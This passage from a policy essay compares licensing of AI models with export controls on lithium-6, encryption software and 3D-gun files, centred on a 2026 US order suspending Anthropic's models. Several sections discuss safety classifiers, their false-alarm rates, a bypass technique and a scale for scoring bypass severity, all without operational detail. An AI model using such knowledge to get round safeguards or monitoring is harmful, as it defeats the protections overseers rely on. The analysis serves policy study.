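The legal question therefore remains open, which favours the government in practice because a company that receives a similar letter has to decide within hours whether to risk criminal penalties. Anthropic chose to obey and negotiate, and it had its models back long before a lawsuit would probably have finished.

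### One shipment or millions of requests

Export rules are designed for a particular item that passes from one party to another. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* contrasts this with a model that people can use from anywhere at any time. Handing over weights is much more like shipping a material, at least until the recipient copies them.

| | Lithium-6 | Hosted model | Weights handed over |
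|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | A few, all known | Up to hundreds of millions | Usually a few, all known |
| Chances to refuse | Once per order | At every request | Once |
| What the supplier sees later | Little | Requests and answers | Little |
| What the supplier can stop | Future shipments | All future use | Future versions |

A lithium supplier knows a great deal about the customer before the sale but very little about what the customer does afterwards. The provider of a hosted model may know only an email address when a customer opens an account, but it can then observe everything the customer asks the model to do. A licence that copied the lithium conditions would therefore concentrate on account opening, when the provider knows least.

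### What is it for?

A lithium buyer's end-use statement is useful because officials can check it against the order. Requests to an AI model are harder to judge, because a programmer fixing a product and a criminal planning a break-in may both ask the model to find flaws in the same code. The dispute over Fable 5 was about this kind of request, which Anthropic regarded as routine defensive work.

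A written statement of purpose would reveal little about most users of a hosted model. The provider can learn far more from what they do over time. Anthropic stores Fable customers' data for 30 days to study bypasses and detect misuse. Someone who asks for flaws in one program might be its developer, but an account that asks for ways into the networks of 50 unrelated hospitals deserves a closer look.

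The number of requests makes it difficult to control what a model is used for. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it would flag 99 malicious requests and about 100,000 harmless ones.

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 99 |
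| Harmless | 9,999,900 | About 100,000 |

Only about one flag in a thousand is correct. Software can refuse every flagged request, but no staff could investigate 100,000 people a day. If the provider cut false alarms to 0.01% of harmless requests, about 1,000 false alarms a day would remain and one flag in 11 would be correct. A large team might be able to investigate that many. These figures are invented, but the same difficulty arises whenever misuse is rare.

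Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a small bypass would reach only borderline material. When the new classifier blocks a request, the user is told, and a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A licence could require a similar arrangement for dangerous subjects, and officials could test whether it worked. Lithium export rules have no equivalent, because a supplier can't make the metal less enriched when someone misuses it.

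Monitoring how customers use a model reduces their privacy. Law firms and software companies give models confidential material, and Anthropic admits that storing it for 30 days causes real difficulties with customers. A foreign defence ministry would probably refuse to let an American company store its requests. Lithium buyers, by contrast, give an assurance about their work without having to let the supplier monitor it.

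A developer that hands over the weights normally can no longer see how the model is used. A bank that runs the model on its own machines can keep every request to itself, so the developer and the licensing authority have to rely on the bank's statement about its use. Prosecutors can still use that statement against the bank if it lied.

An end-use promise is also harder to verify for weights than for lithium. If inspectors find a buyer's two kilograms of lithium-6 in the fusion experiment it described, they know those two kilograms are not in a weapon. But a company can run a model for customer service in one building and a copy for cyberattacks in another, and an inspector who sees the first learns nothing about the second.

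### Who is asking?

A lithium exporter has to identify a company or laboratory and look up its country. In June, Anthropic would have had to establish the citizenship or residence status of each user. A payment card or internet address may suggest a country but doesn't show the user's nationality. A French student in Boston can have an American bank card, and an American on holiday in Paris will appear to be in France.

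Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Business customers matter because one company account may serve thousands of employees with whom the provider has no direct contact. With enough preparation, Anthropic might be able to follow a similar order in future without cutting off Americans.

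Nationality may not be the right thing to check. A ban on foreigners would not stop an American criminal, but one did stop Legion's Canadian developers from working on legal software. Nationality may matter when the danger is a foreign intelligence service, but a capable service could recruit an American or steal an American's account. Officials would learn more by checking who owns a company and what it does, though this would be slower.

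The second June letter came closer to the lithium model because it approved named organisations. Officials can examine about 100 institutions one at a time. According to Semafor, they were already worried about one of Anthropic's partners, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, which they thought had close links to China. Officials make the same kind of judgement about a lithium buyer who might divert the metal.

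OpenAI did something similar on 26 June, at the government's request but not under an order. It released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. But approving customers by name excludes everyone else, and European officials complained about their new dependence on decisions in Washington. A hospital in Lisbon may need help with its software flaws as much as a bank in New York does, but it had no obvious way to get onto the list.

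A better scheme would require stricter checks for more dangerous abilities. The public could use a version with strong safeguards after a basic check, while organisations that needed the more dangerous abilities would go through a full review. Anthropic had already divided its customers this way with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This approach works only for hosted models, because anyone who receives the weights can remove the safeguards. Officials therefore have to vet every recipient of the weights as if it will have the model's full abilities.

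### Passing it on

Export conditions usually follow an item after its first sale. For instance, US rules on nuclear technology apply when a foreign licensee passes the technology to a third country, as the law firm Finnegan notes in its account of a dispute between the reactor company Westinghouse and its Korean rival KEPCO. The order to Anthropic also covered transfers of the models between foreign countries, or to a new holder within the same foreign country, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

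A customer of a hosted model can pass on an account, an answer, or a product that uses the model. Accounts are the easiest to control. If a company in an approved country sells its login to someone else, the provider may notice a change in location or in the kind of requests, and can close the account. Anthropic did roughly that with the contractors who obtained an API key in April.

A model's answers are much harder to control. A user who has received attack code can email it to anyone, and the provider can't take it back. Requiring consent to share every answer would also be absurd, since people use models to write letters, reports and programs meant to be shared. Such a rule might make sense for a narrow class of answers, such as working attack code for software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, but a provider with a good classifier would refuse to write that code for most users.

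Products built on a model are the most awkward case. Legion was building Fable 5 into software for its own customers, and thousands of other businesses build products on hosted models. If every use by a foreigner is an export, a business would have to find out whether its customers, and perhaps their customers, included anyone who needed a licence. Mayer Brown warns that the reasoning behind the June order could apply to any company that offers AI products through the cloud. A workable licence would probably have to regulate what the product can do rather than the nationality of its users.

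A licence could easily require a company to promise, as a lithium buyer does, never to pass on its copy of the weights without US consent, but that promise would be hard to enforce. An inventory check would not reveal a breach, and the developer might learn of one only if the model appeared online.

A consent rule for weights still has some value with honest or careful companies. It makes their duty clear and gives a large business with assets in the United States a good reason to obey. It does much less to deter a recipient that wants the weights for a foreign government, or an employee who can copy them and disappear.

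### Foreign staff

The deemed-export rule covers only technology and source code. It treats the release of either to a person as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, but exempts US citizens and permanent residents wherever they were born. The rule barely affects lithium as a material, so a Brazilian technician in Ohio could handle lithium-6 without an export licence. It matters much more for AI, where the valuable item is information and laboratories recruit worldwide.

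Graylin and Rosenwasser, who study technology policy, estimate in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that up to 70% of technical staff at leading AI laboratories are foreign-born. Many foreign-born engineers are now US citizens or permanent residents, so the figure doesn't support the paper's conclusion that a ban on foreign nationals locks most of the laboratories' own engineers out of their models. But the order still excluded an unknown number of people who were working legally at Anthropic. Rozenshtein points out that some of them might have been needed to fix the problem.

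Export law already has a better approach, which is to let an organisation's licence cover its foreign employees. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Deemed Exports Advisory Opinion* of June 2023 concerned a company licensed to receive controlled technology, some of whose foreign employees were on temporary assignment in the United States. Under the opinion, the company's licence also covered those employees if they were permanent, regular staff and met the other conditions. The second June letter also approved organisations together with their foreign employees. If the first letter had covered Anthropic's own staff in this way, the company could have kept its whole team working on the safeguards.

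The strictness of the rule should depend on what an employee can access. An employee who can only query a hosted model has much the same access as a customer, and the employer can log the queries. One who can copy the weights could quickly do permanent damage. For employees with that access, individual vetting and two-person approval are more useful than a nationality rule, which would exclude loyal foreigners while still admitting disloyal Americans.

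When weights are sent abroad, US officials would have little ability to vet the people who use them. A French company with a licence, for example, might employ engineers from a dozen countries. US officials would have to trust the company and the French authorities, or limit the licence to named staff. The 2025 rule largely took the first approach by exempting regular employees of companies from the listed places.

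### Withdrawing permission

The June order showed that a government can withdraw permission for a hosted model within hours. Anthropic received the letter in the early evening and shut down both models before the end of the day, although it described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If the United States cancelled a lithium licence, it could stop the next shipment, but the lithium already in Singapore would stay there unless the laboratory or the Singaporean authorities agreed to return it.

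Even withdrawing a hosted model has limits, because it prevents new answers but doesn't erase old ones. A criminal who saved attack code on 11 June still had it on 13 June, and a company that had collected enough answers to train its own model could carry on training. A shutdown therefore achieves more if the provider notices misuse early.

It also harms people who have done nothing wrong. Security teams were using Mythos 5 to find flaws before attackers did, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Graylin and Rosenwasser object that a government can contain enriched uranium without such consequences, but not a deployed model, because users come to depend on the service. They slightly overstate the difference, since a reactor operator that loses its fuel supply also has a serious problem. But an operator usually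 has some fuel in stock, while Anthropic's customers lost the service the same evening.

Rasser argues that the government needs proportionate remedies between doing nothing and shutting a model down. Hosted models allow many such remedies. Regulators could require the provider to block a class of requests, send them to a weaker model, limit how many of them an account can make, or restrict a capability to verified organisations. They could also set a deadline and order a shutdown only if the provider missed it. The Fable 5 dispute ended with a better classifier, which officials could in principle have demanded while the model stayed available.

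Sacks says officials asked for a fix before they sent the letter. If so, the threat of a shutdown may have persuaded Anthropic to act quickly. That is a good argument for keeping the power to withdraw a licence, but it doesn't explain why the government had to begin with a ban on every foreign user. A company is also more likely to accept a request if it can see the evidence, and Anthropic says it had received none in writing.

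The response to a bypass could depend on how serious it is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that would score four things: how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone else could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability, because weaker models could do the same. A regulator shouldn't let developers score their own products, but it could use a scale like this to decide between a two-week deadline and an immediate shutdown.

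The licensing process matters as well as the remedy. A lithium exporter can read the factors that officials will consider and apply for a licence before it ships anything. Anthropic, by contrast, received a licence requirement for products it had already released, with no published test for getting a licence or ending the requirement. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a fair and transparent procedure based on technical facts. Customers also have an interest in a predictable process, because a hospital or bank would not want to build its systems on a service that could be withdrawn suddenly and without explanation.

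Withdrawing permission achieves far less once someone else has the weights, since nobody can verify that the recipient has deleted every copy. The best substitute is to supply the weights encrypted, to run only on chips that need regular authorisation from the developer. If the developer withheld it, the model would stop working, unless the recipient had extracted the weights from the chips.

A developer that has published its weights has no such option. If the June letter had gone to such a developer, it could have taken down its website and download page within 90 minutes, but everyone who already had the file could have kept using it.

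## Do controls on secret information offer a better precedent?

Model weights may have more in common with weapon designs or computer programs than with nuclear material, since people can copy weights, designs and programs at almost no cost. The US government has spent decades trying to control nuclear secrets, encryption software and, more recently, files for printing guns. It has sometimes stopped such information from spreading but has hardly ever recovered information that had already spread.

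### Secret from the moment it exists

Most US secrets are government documents that an official has classified, but a stricter rule applies to nuclear weapon information. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor, "Restricted Data" covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing plutonium or enriched uranium, and on using those materials for energy, except what the government has declassified. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because nobody has to classify it. A university physicist who works out something new about weapon design has created a secret, even without using government money or documents.

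In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. They trace nuclear secrecy to the scientists themselves. In 1940 a group reportedly led by the physicist Leo Szilard withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got similar measurements wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Withholding the result may have slowed Germany, but only because its scientists failed to find it independently.

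It is hard to say how much the later law achieved. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have one, but this is probably due more to the scarcity of the materials than to secrecy. Someone who obtains a complete bomb design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whereas a model's weights are the finished product and need only hardware, which can be rented. Controlling weights would therefore depend far more on secrecy than controlling bombs ever has.

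### The *Progressive* case

Only one court has directly considered whether the government can stop a publisher from printing born-secret information. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to run an article about the hydrogen bomb by the activist Howard Morland. Morland had used public sources, but the Energy Department said the article contained Restricted Data. In March a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine from publishing it. He recognised that this restricted free speech but reasoned that the right to speak would mean nothing to people killed in a nuclear war.

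That September, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper called the *Press Connection* printed a letter containing similar material. The government then dropped the case. No higher court ruled on the injunction, and *The Progressive* published its article in November.

The injunction had blocked one magazine's article for about six months. It did not bind other people who had worked out much the same information, and once one of them had published, the government had little left to protect. The *Press Connection* was a local paper, so the letter it printed took time to spread, but a file posted on a popular website can reach dozens of countries within an hour, before a judge has read the government's request for an injunction.

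### Encryption software

Encryption programs are a closer match for weights, because the file itself is the useful product. In the early 1990s the United States listed these programs as munitions, and exporting one generally required a State Department licence. Officials feared that foreign governments and criminals would use encryption to hide from US intelligence.

Companies could usually get approval for mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits. There are about a trillion such keys, and a computer testing a million a second would try them all in 13 days. There are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys, but in July 1998 a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 found the right one in under three days. As computers got faster, the limit became stricter in effect, because the permitted products no longer protected anyone. A limit on training operations instead becomes looser over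 time, because better methods let developers build more capable models without reaching it.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle, and a paper explaining it. Officials told him he needed a licence, and he sued. A district judge ruled in 1996 that human-readable source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed by two votes to one. It found the licensing rules unlawful because they gave officials too much discretion, did not set a firm deadline in every case and did not allow courts to review decisions.

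This victory was narrower than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. The judges wrote that much software is surely not expressive. They expressed no opinion on machine-readable object code, although Mark and Scher say they denied it protection. Bernstein's case set no binding precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place.

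Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computing and the law. He could export the code in a printed book but needed a licence to export it electronically. In 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it, a point governments have relied on ever since.

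The controls loosened in stages. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. From January 2000, developers could post source code for anyone to download if they emailed the government its web address, and since 2021 most have not needed to send the email. Some rules still apply to commercial encryption products.

The lawsuits were only one cause. American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors, and online shopping and banking needed strong encryption. Developers of open-weight models can make similar commercial arguments. But strong encryption mainly protects its users, while the most capable models also help people attack others, which gives the government a better reason to persist with controls.

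### Files for printing guns

In May 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer can make. According to press reports at the time, people downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the company to take them down because it might have exported weapons data without a licence. The company complied, but file-sharing sites already had copies.

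Defense Distributed sued in 2015. The next year a federal appeals court refused to let it resume publication while the case continued. The judges reasoned that if they allowed publication and the company later lost, the files would stay online essentially forever. They decided the request on that basis without ruling on free speech. A government trying to block a model's release during a lawsuit could make the same argument, since the block would delay publication by some months, while an upload is permanent.

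The State Department settled in 2018, but the company kept fighting, this time against New Jersey, according to the law-journal article *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). The state's attorney general ordered the company to stop publishing the files for residents, so for several months it mailed customers USB drives and memory cards instead. That November the legislature made it a crime to distribute such files, by any means, to anyone in New Jersey who was not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The company now screens visitors to its website and turns away most people in New Jersey and everyone outside the United States.

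On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey, ruled for the state in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Krause (2026) wrote in the court's opinion that the First Amendment protects some code but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use".

The company's complaint grouped together plain text about firearms law, drawings of gun parts and files ready to load into a printer, without explaining how anyone used them to express anything. The company had declined a lower court's offer to let it add the missing facts. The court did not rule that gun files are purely functional. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection, because it confirmed that code can be speech.

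The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In its August petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) asked whether the First Amendment covers any code that communicates, or only code with further signs of expressiveness. By September, the Court had told the state to reply (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). The Court does not appear to have decided yet whether to hear the case. If it hears the case, its answer could settle much of the argument about weights.

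### How publication ends legal control

Under US export regulations, unclassified technology or software counts as published once the public can get it and share it without restriction, for instance from a library, an open conference or a public website. Published items generally fall outside the regulations. Licensing something that anyone can obtain would achieve little, and requiring a licence to discuss public information would invite a constitutional challenge.

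When a developer uploads its weights to a public site, the export regulations no longer cover them, so the government loses legal as well as practical control. Any other US company can then send the weights to a customer in Beijing without a licence. Officials kept this exemption in the 2025 rule on model weights.

Americans still may not knowingly help certain foreign weapons programmes or military intelligence services, even with published software. Restrictions can also still apply when a company trains an open model further and keeps the result private, because the result is a new, unpublished file.

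Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have relied on this exemption in June 2026 by arguing that its software was widely disseminated. This argument seems weak, because letting the public use a program is not the same as publishing it. Hundreds of millions of people could send requests to Fable 5, but none of them could download it.

A leak is a harder case because the definition depends on whether the public can get the software and does not clearly require the owner's consent. A thief who posted stolen weights would have broken several laws, but export law might not stop people who downloaded the file afterwards from sending it abroad.

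The exemption does not cover classified information or some encryption software. A 2020 Commerce Department rule also excludes files for making a gun, or a gun's frame or receiver, if someone posts them online in a form ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool. These files need an export licence even though anyone can find them.

*The Open Weight Paradox*, an article on the forum LessWrong, calls the gap for published weights "recognized but effectively unsolvable". The gun rule suggests that the legal half of the problem is easy to solve in theory. The Department could add a similar paragraph for the weights of the most capable models. A US developer would then need a licence before uploading them, and a US website that hosted them without one might face penalties.

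Such a paragraph would in effect require a licence for release, and websites abroad could ignore it. Because it would control publication directly, it would also face the free-speech challenge that ordinary export rules mostly avoid.

### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment bars US governments from abridging the freedom of speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, and no court appears to have decided whether model weights are.

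Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model but not the weights. People write algorithms in programming languages, teach them in universities and discuss them with colleagues. Nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one, and developers use them to instruct a machine rather than to convey ideas to each other. Mark and Scher therefore liken weights to object code.

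Several law professors had reached a similar view of weights earlier. Rozenshtein (2024) describes them as mainly machine-readable instructions in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield add in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that humans don't write weights and can't read them. They compare a safety law to a ban on fires in a dry summer, which is lawful even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies, because it is aimed at fire and not at protest.

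In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) reverses Mark and Scher's ranking. He argues that algorithms are instructions, which courts let governments regulate fairly freely, while a language model's weights are data that represent a huge body of human speech. Developers choose that speech and decide how much each part should count, much as an editor compiles an anthology. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC's.

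He also argues that speech need not be readable in its raw form. A digital photograph is a string of numbers until software turns it into a picture, and the Constitution protects music that has no literal meaning. The photograph is a good counterexample to the claim that numbers cannot be speech, but it is an imperfect match for weights. Its numbers produce one picture, which the photographer chose, while a model's weights can produce essays on both sides of any question, and the developer never imagined most of those essays.

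Other arguments start from the rights of people who use the model. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that the Constitution protects a developer's choices about training data and safeguards. EFF, a digital rights group that challenged the encryption rules in the 1990s, said in June 2026 that "code is still speech" and that people need access to good AI to express themselves freely. It accepted that real cybersecurity risks might justify limited regulation.

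Under the Third Circuit's approach, the strength of a developer's claim would depend heavily on why it publishes. A university team that releases a small model with a paper, so that others can study how its weights represent ideas, can point to an expressive use. A company that releases a three-trillion-weight model mainly so that businesses can run it has a weaker claim, even though researchers will study that model too. The developer would have to state these facts in its complaint, which Defense Distributed failed to do.

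The case for treating weights as functional looks stronger, since most people download them to run them. But whether weights count as functional may matter less than either side suggests. Even judges who protect source code let governments regulate what it does, and nearly everyone in this debate agrees that a law against models that criticise the government would fail in court. A narrow law aimed at models that help people build biological weapons has a good chance of surviving on either view.

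### Would a release licence survive in court?

A "prior restraint" stops speech before it happens, and US courts distrust it more than punishment afterwards. Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds. In a classic prior restraint, the government forbids a publication outright, as it tried to do with *The Progressive*. In an administrative one, people need a permit first. Courts are more willing to accept permit requirements, though how strictly they examine them depends on what the requirements target.

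| Measure | Probable test if the First Amendment applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy order on AI research | Classic prior restraint | Direct, immediate and irreparable harm |
| Release licence that depends on what a model can say | Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule |
| Release licence that ignores the content of speech | Intermediate scrutiny | An important interest and a rule substantially related to it |

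The first test comes from a concurring opinion in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a classified history of the Vietnam War. In September 2025, Mark and Scher doubted that the government could meet this test for AI research, because a judge would have only forecasts of catastrophic harm from AI, whereas everyone in 1979 knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. The cyberattack capabilities of later models might now give the government better evidence, but it would still have to connect the harm to one particular paper. Research ideas, which leak far more easily than weights, therefore have the most legal protection.

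Mark and Scher expect a court to require clear standards for a release licence, a quick decision, a right to appeal to a judge, and a government justification for any refusal. The last condition is awkward for supporters of licensing, who want developers to prove that their models are safe. Mark and Scher want that too, and they do not fully explain how the two burdens fit together. A court might let officials demand test results from the developer but require the officials to show why those results justify a refusal. If the court found that the licence requirement did not depend on the content of speech, these safeguards might not be necessary.

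Mark and Scher find support for a licence in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A charity wanted to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two groups the government had listed as terrorist organisations. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on such help without making the government prove that either group was about to attack. Mark and Scher conclude that officials could restrict a model that might help terrorists build biological weapons, even before anyone had used it that way. However, the ruling covered help given in coordination with known groups, not independent advocacy, and a developer that publishes weights for everyone is not working with any terrorist.

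Congress would also have to act, because the Supreme Court now expects clear legislation before an agency decides a question of great economic importance. Even then, ordinary rulemaking could be too slow. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for White House review of a draft rule, 30 to 60 days for public comment and up to 90 more for a final review. That is as much as eight months, not counting drafting, and a threshold based on training operations could be out of date by the time it took effect. They want Congress to exempt the agency from much of this process.

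Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) recommends building speech protections into any licensing scheme without waiting to learn whether weights are speech. This is sensible, because published standards, deadlines and appeals would also make licensing fairer and more predictable. The encryption rules lost in court in 1999 because they lacked such safeguards, and the June 2026 order to Anthropic also had no published standard.

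Another case shows how officials might abuse a licence. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with agencies and contractors. In *Anthropic v. Department of War* (2026), a federal judge found that the government had retaliated against the company in violation of the First Amendment. The claim concerned the company's public stance, so the ruling did not settle whether weights are speech. An agency with power over every release would have many more chances to punish a critic, and a developer could find it hard to prove why the agency had refused a licence.

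### Duties for the people who hold the file

Secrecy rules suit weights best while few people have copies. A possession licence could require each holder to keep the file confidential, report any leak at once and share copies only with other licensed holders. Trade-secret law already lets a developer sue an employee who takes its weights, but it does not stop the developer from handling them carelessly or publishing them. Ordinary classification would not prevent this either, because it covers only information that the government owns or controls.

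A duty to keep a model's weights secret would be much less intrusive than the rule on Restricted Data, which a physicist can break by discussing an idea they came up with independently. Two teams that train separate models will practically never end up with the same trillion weights, so the duty would bind only people who received the file. Everyone else could still do research and train their own models.

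Courts also tend to enforce secrecy duties that people have accepted. In 1980 the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer, Frank Snepp, give up his earnings from a book because he had broken his promise to let the agency review it before publication. An AI engineer who signed a similar promise in return for access to weights would probably have to keep it. It is less certain that a court would enforce such a promise against a developer. If the developer had to give up any right to publish before it could legally keep a model it had trained, a court might treat that requirement as a ban on release.

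Clearances would carry over too. The 1954 Act opened some nuclear secrets to private industry, and the government now vets company staff who need access to them. AI companies normally lack this help. Clearances reduce the risk of leaks but do not eliminate it. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a top-secret clearance when he shared classified documents in online chat rooms. They spread across the internet in early 2023 and remained there after he pleaded guilty a year later.

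The most serious disclosure offence under the Atomic Energy Act requires an intent to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation. An engineer who posted model weights to impress friends, or because they believed in open software, would have neither intent but could do just as much damage. A law on weights should therefore also punish anyone who knowingly discloses them without permission, whatever the motive.

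Prosecutors might find cases involving weights easier than nuclear ones. Mark and Scher explain that officials often deal with leaks informally because a trial could reveal further secrets. An expert could testify that the fingerprint of the defendant's file matched that of the developer's file without revealing anything useful about the model. If the defendant had altered the file, the expert would have to compare the weights themselves, which a court could arrange in private.

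The legal case is stronger against the person who breaks a duty of secrecy than against people who pass the file on later. In the Pentagon Papers case, the newspapers won the right to publish documents that their source had no permission to release. A court might give model weights less protection than a history of a war, and an order against the first website to host a stolen model could be worth seeking if the government acted within minutes. Prosecuting everyone who shared it afterwards would mean pursuing thousands of people, many of them researchers and hobbyists, and would not take the model away from anyone who meant to misuse it.

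## Does licensing still work when others can make the same thing?

A duty of secrecy binds only the people who receive a file, so it can't stop a competitor from training a similar model and giving it away. US export regulations call this problem "foreign availability". For items controlled on national-security grounds, an exporter can ask the Commerce Department to drop a control if buyers can already get something of comparable quality from a non-US source, in large enough quantities to make the control pointless.

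Lithium-6 would fail that test on quantity because very few producers make it. AI models can meet the quantity requirement, since one published file can supply the whole world. The argument about them is therefore over quality, specifically how much worse the freely available models are and how long they will stay that way.

### Who can make lithium-6?

NEI Magazine, citing the World Nuclear Association, reports that only Russia and China actively produce both lithium isotopes, and that China may simply be buying from Russia. Nuclear developers in other countries do not appear to have access to this supply. Ward and colleagues instead say that China, Russia and North Korea all enrich lithium with mercury.

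The United States has no commercial lithium enrichment, according to SCSP's *U.S. Fusion Supply Chain Report*. The government is building a lithium plant at Oak Ridge, costing between $0.96 billion and $1.6 billion, but it will process only material from existing stockpiles. A US export licence therefore covers a small part of what the world could supply. The licence still matters because Russia and China have agreed to the same rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

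Ordinary lithium is plentiful, and Ward and colleagues expect the world to need more than a million tonnes of it a year by 2040. Separating its isotopes is the hard part. In the mercury process, lithium dissolved in mercury flows past lithium dissolved in water, and slightly more of the lithium-6 ends up in the mercury. Each pass separates very little, so a plant must repeat the exchange many times.

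Between 1953 and 1963, Oak Ridge made 442 tonnes of enriched lithium hydroxide this way, which contained about 100 tonnes of lithium-6. It used 11,000 tonnes of mercury, which is poisonous, and lost about a tenth of it. Ward and colleagues say the pollution was bad enough for the United States to ban the process. A UN treaty, the Minamata Convention, now also restricts mercury mining and trade.

All this helps export officials, because a country that wants to enrich lithium has to obtain columns and pumps that are on the control lists. Ward and colleagues estimate that it also needs 300 to 1,000 tonnes of mercury to produce one tonne of lithium-6 a year.

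Export controls did not stop North Korea from producing lithium-6, though they may have delayed it. In 2017, UN investigators reported that a North Korean company had advertised lithium-6 online, offering 10 kilograms a month. North Korea took eleven years to get from its first fission bomb test, in 2006, to a test of what it called a hydrogen bomb, in 2017. The United States took seven years, and China took less than three. But a poor country with a small weapons programme would probably have been slow without any controls, so the eleven years are only weak evidence that controls caused a delay.

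North Korea's plant also added little to other countries' supply. A foreign buyer would have had to pay for each kilogram and get it past customs, and the plant would have had to enrich more lithium for the next customer.

### What fusion would change

Current enrichment capacity is close to nothing, and a fusion industry would need an enormous amount. At about 100 tonnes of lithium-6 per gigawatt of heat, the ten commercial plants that Ward and colleagues imagine by 2050 would need about 1,000 tonnes, ten times what Oak Ridge made in a decade. (Their conclusion says "several thousands of kilotons", which must be a slip.)

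In their long-run scenario, fusion supplies a fifth of the world's present energy demand and the industry builds 200 plants a year. At 100 tonnes of lithium-6 per plant, the industry would need 20,000 tonnes a year before any recycling.

There is too little mercury for production on that scale. Supplying a single plant over ten years would tie up 3,000 to 10,000 tonnes, while world production is about 2,000 tonnes a year by one of the study's figures and far less by another. China produces about 90% of the world's mercury. So developers are working on methods that use lasers, crown ethers, or algae that take up one isotope more readily. Nobody has publicly shown that any of these methods works on an industrial scale.

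Six companies have received British funding to develop lithium enrichment, and SCSP wants the US government to offer tax credits and loans. If the research succeeds, it will remove much of the scarcity that makes today's export licences effective. A mercury-free plant might also be smaller and easier to hide. One of the laser methods also raises a problem because its earlier developers mainly wanted to use it to enrich uranium. The US company Hexium, which is adapting it for lithium, says such technologies could substantially reduce American dependence on foreign suppliers within three to five years.

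Some enriched lithium will be a by-product. Kairos Power, a US reactor company, purifies lithium-7 for molten-salt coolant, which leaves material richer in lithium-6 than natural lithium. SCSP says the company has no plans to sell this material. It would still be controlled under the export list, even though Kairos set out to make lithium-7, which is not controlled.

Licensing could still work after this change. Governments license uranium enrichment by private companies and could do the same for lithium. But they would need rules in place before the plants spread, and most countries do not currently require a domestic licence for lithium enrichment.

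### How far behind are the free models?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight release, he finds the first date on which a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score on one long-running index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Raschka calculates that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, but it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

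Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level when Anthropic released it on 9 June, three days before the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using it. On 1 December, less than six months after that order, Amazon published Ergo's weights, letting anyone in the world download a model of about the same general ability. A licensing requirement for public release could have stopped Amazon but not Moonshot, which had released a better model four weeks earlier.

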